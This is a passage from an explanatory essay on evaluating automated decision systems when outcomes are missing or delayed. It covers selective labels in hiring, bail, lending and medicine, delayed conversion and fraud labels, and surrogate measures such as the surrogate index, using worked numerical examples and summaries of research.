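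More applications don't narrow this range. With 100,000 applicants, 10,000 acceptances and 8,000 successes, the employer would know the success rate of accepted applicants to within about one percentage point, instead of about eight. But accuracy over all decisions could still be anywhere from 8% to 98%. The range is 90 points wide because the tool still rejects 90% of applicants.

Now suppose the employer also admits 50 of the 900 rejected applicants, chosen at random, and 20 of them succeed. The estimated success rate among rejected applicants is about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 54%. Each of the 50 represents 18 rejected applicants, so the tool wrongly rejected an estimated 20 × 18 = 360 people. Its accuracy over the original 1,000 decisions is about 62%, and probably between 50% and 74%. Processing 99,000 more applications without random admissions could not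 have produced this estimate.

The employer still doesn't know which 360 of the 900 people it should have accepted. If it accepted all 900, it would also accept 540 who would fail. To do better, it needs something that distinguishes the two groups, and 50 cases may be too few to find it.

### How retraining can entrench a mistake

Developers often update a model by retraining it on recent outcomes, which come only from the people the previous version accepted. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, divide this cycle into three steps: fit a model to the existing records, use it to make decisions, and add the outcomes of the positive decisions to the records. They say a system "censors" a group if it never gives anyone in that group a positive decision.

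A single batch of bad records can start this. In one of their examples, restated here in terms of loans, 70 of 100 people of a certain type would repay. Recording errors list 40% of the repayments as defaults, so the records show 42 repayments and 58 defaults. A model trained on these records that requires at least a 50% chance of repayment refuses everyone of this type. The lender then stops lending to them, so later records don't include them, and retraining can't correct the mistake even if the recording errors stop. Retraining would correct an error that made these borrowers look too safe, because the lender would see them default. Hogarth and colleagues described the same asymmetry in managers who abandon a new process after one bad result.

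Chien and colleagues simulated three other ways a system could start to shut a group out, and compared each with a system that didn't. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| What started it | AUC on the system's own records (comparison system) | AUC on the whole population (comparison system) |
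|---|---|---|
| The first training data left out the group's successes | 0.811 (0.795) | 0.660 (0.756) |
| A one-off change to the approval threshold | 0.790 (0.774) | 0.638 (0.756) |
| A shift in one of the group's recorded characteristics | 0.787 (0.756) | 0.614 (0.756) |

In the first simulation, the group made up 15% of the population and its members' approval rate stayed at zero. In all three simulations, the system that shut people out scored higher on its own records than the comparison system, because the people it was wrong about weren't in those records. Anyone choosing between the two on routine performance figures would have picked the worse one.

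These datasets are artificial, so they show that the mechanism works but not how common it is. Chien and colleagues also point out that a system may be right to keep refusing a group if its members would default. But justified and unjustified refusals leave the same records. In the credit version, people can't get a loan without a credit history or build a history without a loan. Chien and colleagues put the number of US consumers in this position at about 26 million.

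This is strong theoretical support for the detection claim, because retraining, the usual fix for out-of-date models, won't necessarily remove a fault that causes wrongful rejections.

### Estimating without new outcomes

Admitting people a tool would reject costs money, so researchers have tried to infer those people's outcomes from existing records. Each method uses an assumption in place of the missing outcomes.

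Bounds need the weakest assumptions. The range of 8% to 98% assumes nothing about the rejected applicants. If the employer assumes that they would have succeeded no more often than the accepted ones, at most 720 of the 900 would have succeeded, and the range becomes 26% to 98%. That is still too wide to be very useful as a measure of accuracy.

Bounds are more useful for comparing two systems, because outcomes that affect both equally cancel out. Suppose a second tool makes the same decisions as the first, except that it also rejects ten of the accepted applicants, of whom only two succeeded. The first tool is right about two of these ten and the second about eight, so the second makes six more correct decisions per 1,000 applicants, however many of the 900 people both tools reject would have succeeded.

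Liu, Molinari and Velez take this further. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each of two groups and fairness by the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. They show how to test whether a current algorithm could be efficient, meaning that no alternative improves one of these measures without worsening another. If it can't be efficient under any possible set of missing outcomes, they construct an alternative that improves accuracy for both groups without reducing fairness. This could matter in American employment law, where a hiring procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's legitimate interests. The paper is a preliminary draft whose empirical applications are still in development.

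Reweighting gives a single estimate instead of a range, but it requires stronger assumptions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants have relevant experience and 900 don't. Before the tool was introduced, a manager hired 80 of the experienced applicants, of whom 72 succeeded, and 20 of the others, of whom eight succeeded. Each experienced hire represents 100 / 80 = 1.25 applicants, and each inexperienced hire represents 900 / 20 = 45. The weighted total is 72 × 1.25 + 8 × 45 = 450, so an estimated 45% of all applicants would have succeeded if hired.

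This estimate is right only if the manager's choices within each group had nothing to do with who would succeed, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". If she picked the 20 best inexperienced applicants, the true figure is lower. The estimate is also sensitive to single outcomes, and would have fallen by 45 people if one more of the 20 had failed.

If she had hired no inexperienced applicants, the weight would be 900 / 0, which is undefined, and the method would fail. Reweighting works only if every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance, an assumption called positivity or overlap. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels, because experts consistently refuse the cases they find easy. In New Hampshire, some people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there is no record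 of how they would have behaved if released. Chang and Wiens make a similar point about doctors who test only patients with certain symptoms. An automated system with a fixed threshold is the extreme case, since everyone below the threshold has no chance of acceptance. An inconsistent manager leaves better evidence because she sometimes hires the kinds of people she usually rejects, and their outcomes can then be observed.

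Another approach is to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* does this to estimate how differently a system treats two groups. Chang and Wiens estimate how likely each untested patient is to be ill, accounting for how likely doctors were to test that patient, then retrain the model on those estimates and repeat. In simulations and in a task based on sepsis data, this narrowed the gap between groups without making the model worse at ranking patients overall. But the method can't learn about kinds of patients whom doctors never test, and its causal model leaves out signs of illness that influenced the doctor but weren't in the data. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* considers the harder case, where doctors order tests partly because of information that isn't in the heart trace.

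Some recent work addresses missing outcomes and population changes together. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses "doubly robust" estimation, which combines reweighting with predicted outcomes and, in its standard form, is accurate if either part is. The paper warns that performance may be much worse among people whose outcomes were systematically missing from the training data, even when a population change looks harmless among people with known outcomes.

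### Treating agreement as an answer

Where every expert refuses a case, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova suggest treating the refusal as the label. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which is possible because the records include every decision. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of acceptance, they assume the experts were right and add the case to the training data as a negative.

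They tried this on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the county learns whether a child went into care within two years only if someone investigated. The method barely changed measured performance on the real data, since few referrals were almost certain to be refused investigation. In a partly artificial version with many such referrals, the ordinary model did badly on them, but this showed up only when the researchers included those cases in the evaluation.

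*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the method, for records in which only one expert saw each case. It checks whether the predicted decision depends on the records of many experts or just a few. On the hotline data, it improved precision for high-risk cases that the usual label, removal from the home, had missed.

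They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistake or a prejudice, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out. I think this is close to a fatal weakness for finding wrongful rejections. If every manager wrongly turns away applicants with a gap in their work history, the method records those applicants as failures, and the model then appears accurate when it rejects them too.

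### Lenient and strict judges

Disagreement among decision-makers can be more informative than agreement. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a method that relies on some decision-makers saying yes more often than others.

Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 do. An analyst takes the 90 people the lenient judge released and has an algorithm choose the 20 with the highest predicted risk to be jailed. If those 20 include nine of the 18 who missed court, the other nine are among the remaining 70. The algorithm would then match the strict judge's release rate with nine missed court dates instead of 12. The analyst doesn't have to guess anyone's behaviour, because everyone in the comparison was actually released.

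Contraction works even if the judges use information that the algorithm lacks, such as how a defendant behaves in court. But the judges must receive comparable defendants and differ in leniency. The method also cannot test a rule that releases someone the lenient judge jailed. In the example, the ten people that judge jailed stay in jail throughout, so the comparison tests the algorithm together with those ten decisions. If the most lenient judge heard few cases, the results will also be noisy.

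An employer that replaces twenty managers with one tool loses this source of evidence, because the tool applies the same standard to everyone. The employer could recover some of that evidence by using different thresholds in different branches, provided the applicants are similar across branches.

The best-known study of this kind is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. They trained an algorithm on New York City bail records to predict what defendants would do if released, and compared it with the judges. Courts there assigned cases to judges almost at random, so it was reasonable to compare strict judges with lenient ones. In one simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court,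 but violent and other crimes also fell. The algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

The comparison between judges is the more reliable evidence. Jailing 41.9% fewer people would mean releasing many whom judges had jailed, and nobody saw how those people would have behaved if released. Estimates of their behaviour have to rely partly on people with similar records whom judges released. The judges may also have had aims that the algorithm didn't measure, although the results for violent crime and race address two of the obvious ones.

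Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) tested how valuable judges' private information is by studying bail decisions in which judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Private information therefore seems to help a minority of judges, and a study that assumed it was always worthless would miss those judges.

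Ashesh Rambachan's more cautious estimate is that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is compatible with the 90% figure because Rambachan looked for systematic mistakes in judges' decisions as a whole, whereas Angelova and colleagues looked only at overrides.

All of these studies examine past decisions. A court that adopts an algorithm may see smaller gains, since judges can ignore it. New Jersey introduced algorithmic risk assessment and its pretrial jail population fell, but Liu, Raji and colleagues caution that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms to prosecution.

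### Paying to find out

Random acceptance doesn't depend on assumptions about why the system rejected people. It meets both conditions for reweighting, because the employer knows the acceptance probabilities it set and none of them is zero. The probabilities don't have to be equal. An employer could accept one in ten people just below the threshold and one in a hundred of those far below it, then weight the first group by 10 and the second by 100.

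An organisation needs to accept about 370 would-be rejections at random to estimate a 40% success rate among them to within five percentage points. That is a large share of 900 rejections but a tiny share of 900,000. Checking is therefore less of a burden per decision in larger systems, so the organisations that run the largest automated systems have the weakest excuse for not doing it.

Dennis Wei (not the Wei of "verifier's law") works out when this kind of experiment is worthwhile in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020). He assigns 1 − c to an acceptance that succeeds, −c to one that fails and 0 to a rejection, so accepting a group is worthwhile if more than a share c of its members succeed. Suppose a lender earns $200 on a repaid loan and loses $800 on a default, which makes c equal to 0.8. It knows only that either 90% or 60% of a new group of borrowers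 will repay, with equal probability. On average 75% will, so each loan loses $50, and 20 test loans lose $1,000. If the group turns out to be good, every later loan earns $100. With 1,000 later loans, the even chance of earning $100,000 is worth $50,000, far more than the test costs, even allowing for some error in reading the results. That chance is worth only $500 if there are ten later loans, which is less than the test costs.

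In Wei's model, a lender should be more lenient early on, when it learns more from each outcome, and become stricter as evidence accumulates. If it values distant profits less than immediate ones, it should eventually stop lending to a group with poor results, and it then learns nothing more about that group. A good group that had an unlucky start can therefore be shut out permanently, even though the lender has acted sensibly throughout. If the lender cares only about its long-run average profit, it should always keep some chance of accepting applicants.

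The model leaves out harm to people wrongly refused, because that harm depends on outcomes nobody sees. As in Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, an organisation that bears little of the harm will check less than is best for everyone. A regulator might therefore want more random acceptance than a lender would choose.

Random acceptance can also hurt the people it selects. Chien and colleagues mention job insecurity, damaged credit and unnecessary medical tests. Their other safeguard is recourse, telling rejected people what they could change to get a positive decision. Recourse also makes new outcomes observable, and in their simulations it worked best when the changes actually improved people's chances of success. Otherwise, people can meet the model's criteria without becoming better borrowers. Chien and colleagues suggest combining recourse with random acceptance when nobody knows which changes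 matter.

Random audits are cheaper and safer when the outcome exists but is hidden. An email provider can read a random sample of its spam folder without delivering any of it, and a benefits agency can reinvestigate a random sample of refusals. Waiting for appeals is a poor substitute, since people who appeal may differ from those who don't. Employers can't audit the job performance of applicants they never hired, but some researchers have tested résumé screening that deliberately selects some applicants to learn from the results.

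### When the decision changes the outcome

With selective labels, some outcomes are missing. The outcome for the student who passed after tutoring was recorded, but the decision may have changed it. Guerdan and colleagues treat these as separate sources of bias, and recording outcomes for more cases fixes only the first.

Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 45 of the 60 from deteriorating. The hospital accurately records an outcome for every patient, but only 15 of the 100 deteriorated, so 85% of the warnings look false even though 60% were correct.

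Retraining makes this worse, because the new model learns that patients like these rarely deteriorate and stops flagging them. Doctors no longer treat them early, and 60 of the next 100 deteriorate. In this case the mistake does eventually show up in the outcomes, but only because patients are harmed.

To measure how good the warnings are, the hospital could hide a random half of them. If 60% of the patients with hidden warnings deteriorated, and 15% of those whose warnings doctors saw, the hospital would know how accurate the warnings were and how much the response helped. Hiding warnings would be unethical if doctors already knew the treatment worked. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues describe the same difficulty in judging predictions in child welfare, where a social worker's visit may itself make a child safer.

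A published model can also change who applies and how they behave, for instance when borrowers adjust their finances to suit a known scoring rule. Researchers call this performative prediction. They look for a stable model, which stays the same when developers retrain it on the population it helped create. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a lender that repeatedly retrains only on accepted applicants can end up arbitrarily far from the stable model.

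A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose doctors expect 100 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest not to recover, and withdraw life support from all of them. Even if ten would have recovered, all 100 die and every prediction looks correct. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates a model in the ordinary way on patients whose outcome is certain. For the rest, it asks experts how each patient would have done with continued treatment and compares the model's predictions with their answers. The experts may share the treating doctors' pessimism, but no hospital could randomly continue or withdraw life support to find out who would have recovered.

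## Outcomes that arrive late: delayed labels and early substitutes

Anyone willing to wait can check a late outcome, but organisations rarely stop making decisions in the meantime, and the delay can mislead them. They may count outcomes before most have arrived, train on labels from a population that has since changed, or collect outcomes so slowly that they mistake a real fault for chance. Many use an early measure instead, which often works but led to deaths in one well-known medical case.

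### Counting too early

Online advertisers often pay only when someone clicks an ad and then buys something, which the industry calls a conversion. The company showing the ad has to estimate the chance of a conversion in advance. Some purchases follow within a second of the click, and others take weeks. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) points out that nobody ever observes a "no", because a person who hasn't bought yet may still buy something later.

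Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, separates the chance that a click ever leads to a purchase from the time the purchase takes. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the model in detail. It assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, so a purchase that is still to come is equally likely to arrive on the next day however long ago the click was. The share of clicks with a recorded purchase after *e* days is then

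p × (1 − exp(−λe))

Here p is the true conversion rate and λ is 1 divided by the average delay. Suppose 10% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase and the average delay is 30 days. After ten days, 1 − exp(−10/30), or about 28%, of those purchases have happened, so the recorded rate is about 2.8%.

| Days since the click | Recorded rate if the true rate is 10% | Recorded rate if the true rate is 20% | Chance that a click with no purchase yet will still lead to one (true rate 10%) |
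|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| 30 | 6.3% | 12.6% | 3.9% |
| 60 | 8.6% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| 90 | 9.5% | 19.0% | 0.6% |

The last column shows how the model handles cases with no purchase so far. After 90 days without a purchase, it is fairly safe to record a "no". After ten days it is too early to tell, and a system that records a "no" anyway will underestimate how well its advertisements work.

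Early counts can also hide a fault. Suppose the recorded outcome is an error instead of a purchase, and a fault doubles the true error rate from 10% to 20%. After ten days, the recorded rate for the new cases is 5.7%, well below the 10% in the old, complete records. An analyst comparing the two would think the system had improved, and the new rate wouldn't pass 10% until the cases were three weeks old. The analyst should instead compare the new rate with the old cases' rate at ten days, which was 2.8%. That comparison shows the doubling without waiting for the remaining outcomes, but it fails if the delays have changed. If the average delay grows from 30 days to 60, an unchanged error rate of 10% will show up as 1.5% after ten days.

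An early estimate of a loan default rate can be too high or too low. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 three-year loans, and after a year 30 borrowers have defaulted and ten have repaid early. Defaults are 75% of the settled loans and 3% of all the loans, while the final rate might be 8%.

Estimating the true rate and the delay together is hard at first. A true rate of 10% with an average delay of 30 days gives almost the same records on day 10 as a true rate of 20% with an average delay of 65 days. By day 90 the recorded rates would be 9.5% and about 15%, but by then much of the wait is over. Safari and colleagues met this kind of difficulty in two months of click data from the advertising company Criteo. Chapelle's method often failed to produce a stable answer in the first two weeks, when few purchases had arrived. Their own method first counts every click without a purchase as a "no", then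 corrects for the share of purchases that should still be on the way. In the simplest case, this means dividing the 2.8% recorded by day 10 by 0.28, the share of purchases expected by then. Their method ran about 21 times faster than Chapelle's and predicted the eventual outcomes better. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, instead reweight the training examples to correct for late purchases recorded as negatives, and report gains both in a live test and on past data.

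All of these corrections depend on knowing roughly how long outcomes take. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) drops the assumption that delays follow an exponential distribution, because real delays may not. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021), a Google paper, found that delays differ between advertisers, change over time and are sometimes very long. The Criteo data allow only 30 days for a purchase, which would miss 37% of purchases given the delays in the table above.

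### What changes during the wait

Even a complete set of old labels can be a poor guide to the present. Card fraud is a good example, because criminals change their methods and card companies receive some labels much sooner than others.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a card fraud detection system works. Fixed rules block the most obvious frauds. A statistical model then ranks the authorised payments by risk, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards to ask whether the payments were theirs. The cardholders' answers arrive quickly but cover very few payments. Labels for the rest come later, when a cardholder disputes a payment or when enough time has passed for the company to assume that it was genuine. A fraud that neither the investigators nor the cardholder noticed therefore enters the training data as a genuine payment.

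The researchers had records of more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They replayed the records as if investigators could check 100 cards a day and all other labels arrived after seven days. They then compared models trained on different labels. The results below are for 2014–15.

| Labels used for training | Share of alerts that were fraud | AUC over all payments |
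|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels and late labels, in two separate models with averaged scores | 77% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 73% | 0.87 |
| Labels for every payment in the past week, with no delay | 63% | 0.96 |
| Investigators' labels and late labels, pooled in one model | 61% | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 57% | 0.94 |

No card company could build the model with no delay, but it shows the effect of waiting. It learned from seven days of complete labels, and the late-label model learned from eight. The main difference was that the late-label model's data was a week older, which lowered the share of correct alerts from 63% to 57%. In the 2013 data, the share fell from 58% to 50%. These results support the reliability claim, because the comparison comes close to changing only the feedback time while keeping the task the same. However, the test used past data, and a one-week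 delay is weak evidence about delays of years.

The choice of payments to label mattered as well as the speed of labelling. A small number of investigators' labels produced better alerts than immediate labels for every payment, because investigators look at suspicious payments and the model has to tell frauds from false alarms among those. Pooling the investigators' labels with the late labels lost this advantage because there were far more late labels. But a model trained only on suspicious payments was worse at ranking ordinary ones, with an AUC of 0.87.

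More feedback could also make up for a longer wait. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues raised the delay from seven days to 15 but also doubled the period of investigators' labels from 15 days to 30, the share of checked cards that turned out to be fraudulent went from 37% to 38%. A model that they never updated managed 23%, against 24% for one that they updated with late labels only. The gap was wider in 2013, at 20% against 24%. (One sentence in the paper has the model without updates doing better, which contradicts its own table.)

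The investigators' labels are selective, since the model chooses which cards they check. The researchers tried to correct for this with the kind of reweighting used for rejected applicants, but the share of correct alerts from the model trained only on these labels fell from 73% to 68% in 2014–15 and from 73% to 59% in 2013. This happened because the method gave the least weight to the riskiest payments, which were the most important ones for the model to learn from. The same correction did work in a trial where the researchers drew the labelled payments at random from those above €500.

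Random checks would give the company unbiased labels, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues rule them out because each one takes an investigator away from a suspicious card. Random checks are also much better suited to common errors than to rare ones. With fraud at 0.2%, five random checks a day would find about four frauds in a year, too few to estimate the fraud rate with any precision.

### Monitoring without labels

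While a company waits for outcomes, it can still monitor a system's inputs and outputs. This can reveal some faults that outcome records would never show. For example, the fault in the first section added 30 wrongful rejections a day to a system making 1,000 decisions a day. If the system normally rejects about half of its applicants, the fault would raise weekly rejections from about 3,500 to 3,710, while chance alone would usually move the total by only about 40. Someone counting rejections could notice the fault within a week.

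The count wouldn't prove that anything was wrong, because a weaker group of applicants would also raise it. Suppose a medical test catches 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients are ill, the test flags 13.5% of patients and classifies 94.5% of all patients correctly. One month it flags 30.5%. An outbreak that raised the share of ill patients to 30% would explain the increase, and the test would still be right for 93.5% of patients. A fault that caused more false alarms among the usual patients could produce the same increase, but accuracy would fall to 77.5%.

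More detailed information about the inputs can help estimate accuracy before outcomes are known. Suppose a lender's model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 80% of self-employed ones, and the self-employed share of applicants rises from 20% to 50%. Before any of the new loans are settled, the lender can estimate that overall accuracy has fallen from 92% to 87.5%. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of cases changes but each kind of case turns out as it did before. Now suppose a recession causes more self-employed borrowers to default, and the model is right about only 70% of them. True accuracy falls to 82.5%, but the lender's estimate stays at 87.5% because the applications look the same.

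A better calculation would not fix the estimate, because the inputs are identical in both cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on new cases without assuming something about how the world has changed, even with full knowledge of the old data and the new inputs. Assuming covariate shift makes an estimate possible, and so does assuming label shift, where outcomes become more or less common but cases with a given outcome look the same as before, as in the outbreak. A method that relies on one of these assumptions can fail under the other, and no single method works for every kind of change.

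Methods for estimating a model's accuracy without labels differ mainly in their assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) describes several. One requires the user to specify roughly which features have changed, another requires access to the inside of the model, and a third assumes that the user knows how common each outcome is. The paper's own method allows the outcomes and a few features to change together. Users who can get a small number of labels can also choose which cases to label to learn the most about accuracy.

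Label-free monitoring can therefore warn of a problem, such as a software update that suddenly doubles the number of rejections, but it is unreliable as a measurement. It is least useful when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, as in the recession, which is also when waiting for outcomes does the most harm.

### Too few outcomes

Some organisations can't detect a fault even after the outcomes arrive, because they don't have enough of them. Suppose 5% of an employer's hires fail in the job, and a change to its hiring tool raises this to 6%. The standard formula for the number of cases needed in each period is

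n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With rates of 0.05 and 0.06, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1039 / 0.0001, or about 8,150 people before the change and as many after it.

An employer that hires 500 people a year would need about 16 years to collect 8,150 outcomes. If it knew the old failure rate exactly, it would need only about 3,900 new cases, but collecting them would still take nearly eight years. It would expect 25 failures a year before the change and 30 after, but chance alone usually moves the yearly count by about five. The employer would probably replace the tool long before it had enough evidence to judge it.

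By contrast, about 185,000 card payments arrived each day in the 2014–15 data, so 8,150 arrived in just over an hour. A large lender might wait three years for its loans to settle and then detect a small change almost immediately. The employer could learn how each hire turned out within a month and still need 16 years to detect a similar change. The detection claim is only about how late the checks come, but the number of outcomes per year can matter just as much.

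The size of the fault matters even more. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes only about 430 cases in each period, which is less than a year of hiring for this employer. Small organisations can therefore detect a severe fault, but are unlikely to detect a modest decline on their own. The company that sells the hiring tool is better placed to do so. If 50 employers of this size used the same tool and reported their outcomes in the same way, the seller would have 8,150 outcomes in about four months.

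### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

A surrogate can help when outcomes arrive late or are scarce. A school might use test scores to estimate an effect on later earnings, and a cancer researcher might use tumour size to estimate an effect on survival.

It isn't enough for a surrogate to predict the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write as

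W ⊥ Y | S, X

W is the treatment, Y is the late outcome, S is the surrogate, and X is what the researchers knew about each person beforehand. The formula means that among people with the same S and X, knowing who received the treatment does not help predict the outcome. For an automated system, the treatment might be a switch from an old model to a new one.

Suppose a job-training programme raises the share of people in work after 18 months from 50% to 60%. In older records, 70% of people with a job at 18 months also had one nine years after the start, compared with 40% of those without. If Prentice's condition holds and the older records still apply, the programme should raise employment at nine years by 10% × (70% − 40%), or three percentage points.

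But suppose motivation explains the pattern in the older records. Motivated people tend to have jobs both early and late, and the early job itself makes no difference. The ten extra people in every 100 who found early jobs through the programme then have a 40% chance of working at nine years, the same as if they hadn't taken part, so the true long-term effect is zero. Among people with an early job, 65% of the programme's participants would be working at nine years, compared with 70% of non-participants. Prentice's condition therefore fails, but nobody could detect this at 18 months.

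*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) separates the two ways the condition can fail. An unrecorded factor, such as motivation, may affect both the early measure and the late outcome, or the treatment may affect the late outcome without acting through the early measure. In either case, the treatment can improve the early measure while making the late outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

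The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed in the late 1980s that a treatment can improve an early substitute while worsening the outcome it predicts. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and some prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The trial's investigators first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients who had responded to take either the drug or a placebo. Patients who took encainide or flecainide died at a higher rate than those who took the placebo, and the investigators stopped giving both drugs early. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but also affected the heart in ways that a count of those beats didn't capture.

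### Combining several early measures

One remedy is to use several early measures, in the hope that together they cover all the routes from the treatment to the outcome. Athey and colleagues combine them into a surrogate index, which is the late outcome that older records would predict for someone with those early results:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The method needs an experiment that records who received the treatment and their early results, and older records that contain both early results and late outcomes. The older records don't need to show who was treated. Researchers use them to work out the formula, apply it to everyone in the experiment, and compare the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by four points and reading scores by two. If the older records link each maths point to a rise of 0.5 percentage points in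 the graduation rate and each reading point to a rise of 0.25, the estimated effect is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points.

The estimate is right if three conditions hold. The experiment must assign treatment independently of anything else that affects the results, as random assignment does. The early measures must satisfy Prentice's condition. They must also predict the late outcome in the experiment just as they did in the older records, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability. In their advertising example, people who click on an informative advertisement often go on to buy the product. A formula based on records of such advertisements would greatly overrate a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying. Adding the time that visitors spend on the seller's website would reduce the error.

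Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions can't be tested with the two datasets the method uses, and they derive limits on how wrong the estimate could be. Checking whether the method works in practice requires applying it to a case where the late outcomes are already known.

They did so with GAIN, a job-training programme that California tested in a randomised trial at four sites, with nine years of results. They hid the late outcomes in Riverside, as if the trial there had only just started. For Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, they hid who had received the training, so that the data resembled ordinary records. Using six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits, they produced an estimate close to the real nine-year effect in Riverside. The standard error of the estimated effect on average employment was also 35% smaller than in the direct nine-year comparison, which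 would have needed about 2.4 times as many people to match that precision.

This is a demanding test because the method recovered an answer that had been hidden. But the older records came from the same programme in the same state over the same period, so comparability was unusually likely to hold. The researchers also needed the nine-year results to learn that six quarters were enough. Part of the gain in precision comes from assuming that Prentice's condition holds, so if it doesn't, the estimate may be precise but wrong. Athey and colleagues accept that one success isn't conclusive, and they propose a library of surrogates that have matched late outcomes in several studies. The research group Opportunity Insights has asked other researchers to contribute to such a library.

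*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares an index with cruder early measures by using each to decide how to target customers, then tracking revenue for 18 months. After the first month of data, the index's estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on the full 18 months. Targeting on the index also worked, but targeting on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing.

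### Evidence from online platforms

Online companies have tested early measures more often than anyone else, because they run thousands of randomised experiments a year and can keep a few running longer. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change direction between the short and the long run. At Netflix, the decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

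They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the same outcome measured earlier. To estimate how many people will use a service in six months, someone can start by counting how many use it this week. This favours tasks whose outcome has an early version, such as loan default, where the early version is a missed first payment. Whether a new employee stays for 30 days is an early version of retention, but not of job performance.

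Effects changed direction over time mostly in a few kinds of experiment, including some in which a company made its content worse. For a random group of users, Facebook removed several quality measures from its ranking system, including one that penalised clickbait. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. YouTube did the opposite and ranked "trashy" videos lower. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months. A company that judged either change by its first few weeks would have made the wrong choice. Training a model to increase an early measure could lead to the same mistake.

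People can also spoil a surrogate by trying to raise it. One participant described how a company might notice that users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, and start sending everyone a notification on day seven. More users would be active on day seven, but that activity would no longer predict later activity as it had before. An organisation that monitors a model through an early measure should therefore avoid training the model on the same measure.

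An early measure can get the direction of a long-term effect right but its size wrong. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. In a 21-month experiment there, several methods that used ordinary records to estimate the long-term effect were biased, and some got its direction wrong. The participants therefore preferred surrogates based on past experiments. Sigerson and colleagues add that a surrogate from one class of experiment, such as notifications, may be misleading in another, such as ranking.

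This evidence is encouraging but narrower than it looks. Two months is short compared with a three-year loan, and the 95% figure is about decisions, not the size of effects. Companies also stop experiments that are clearly going badly, so their long-run records include few of the changes that did the most harm. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

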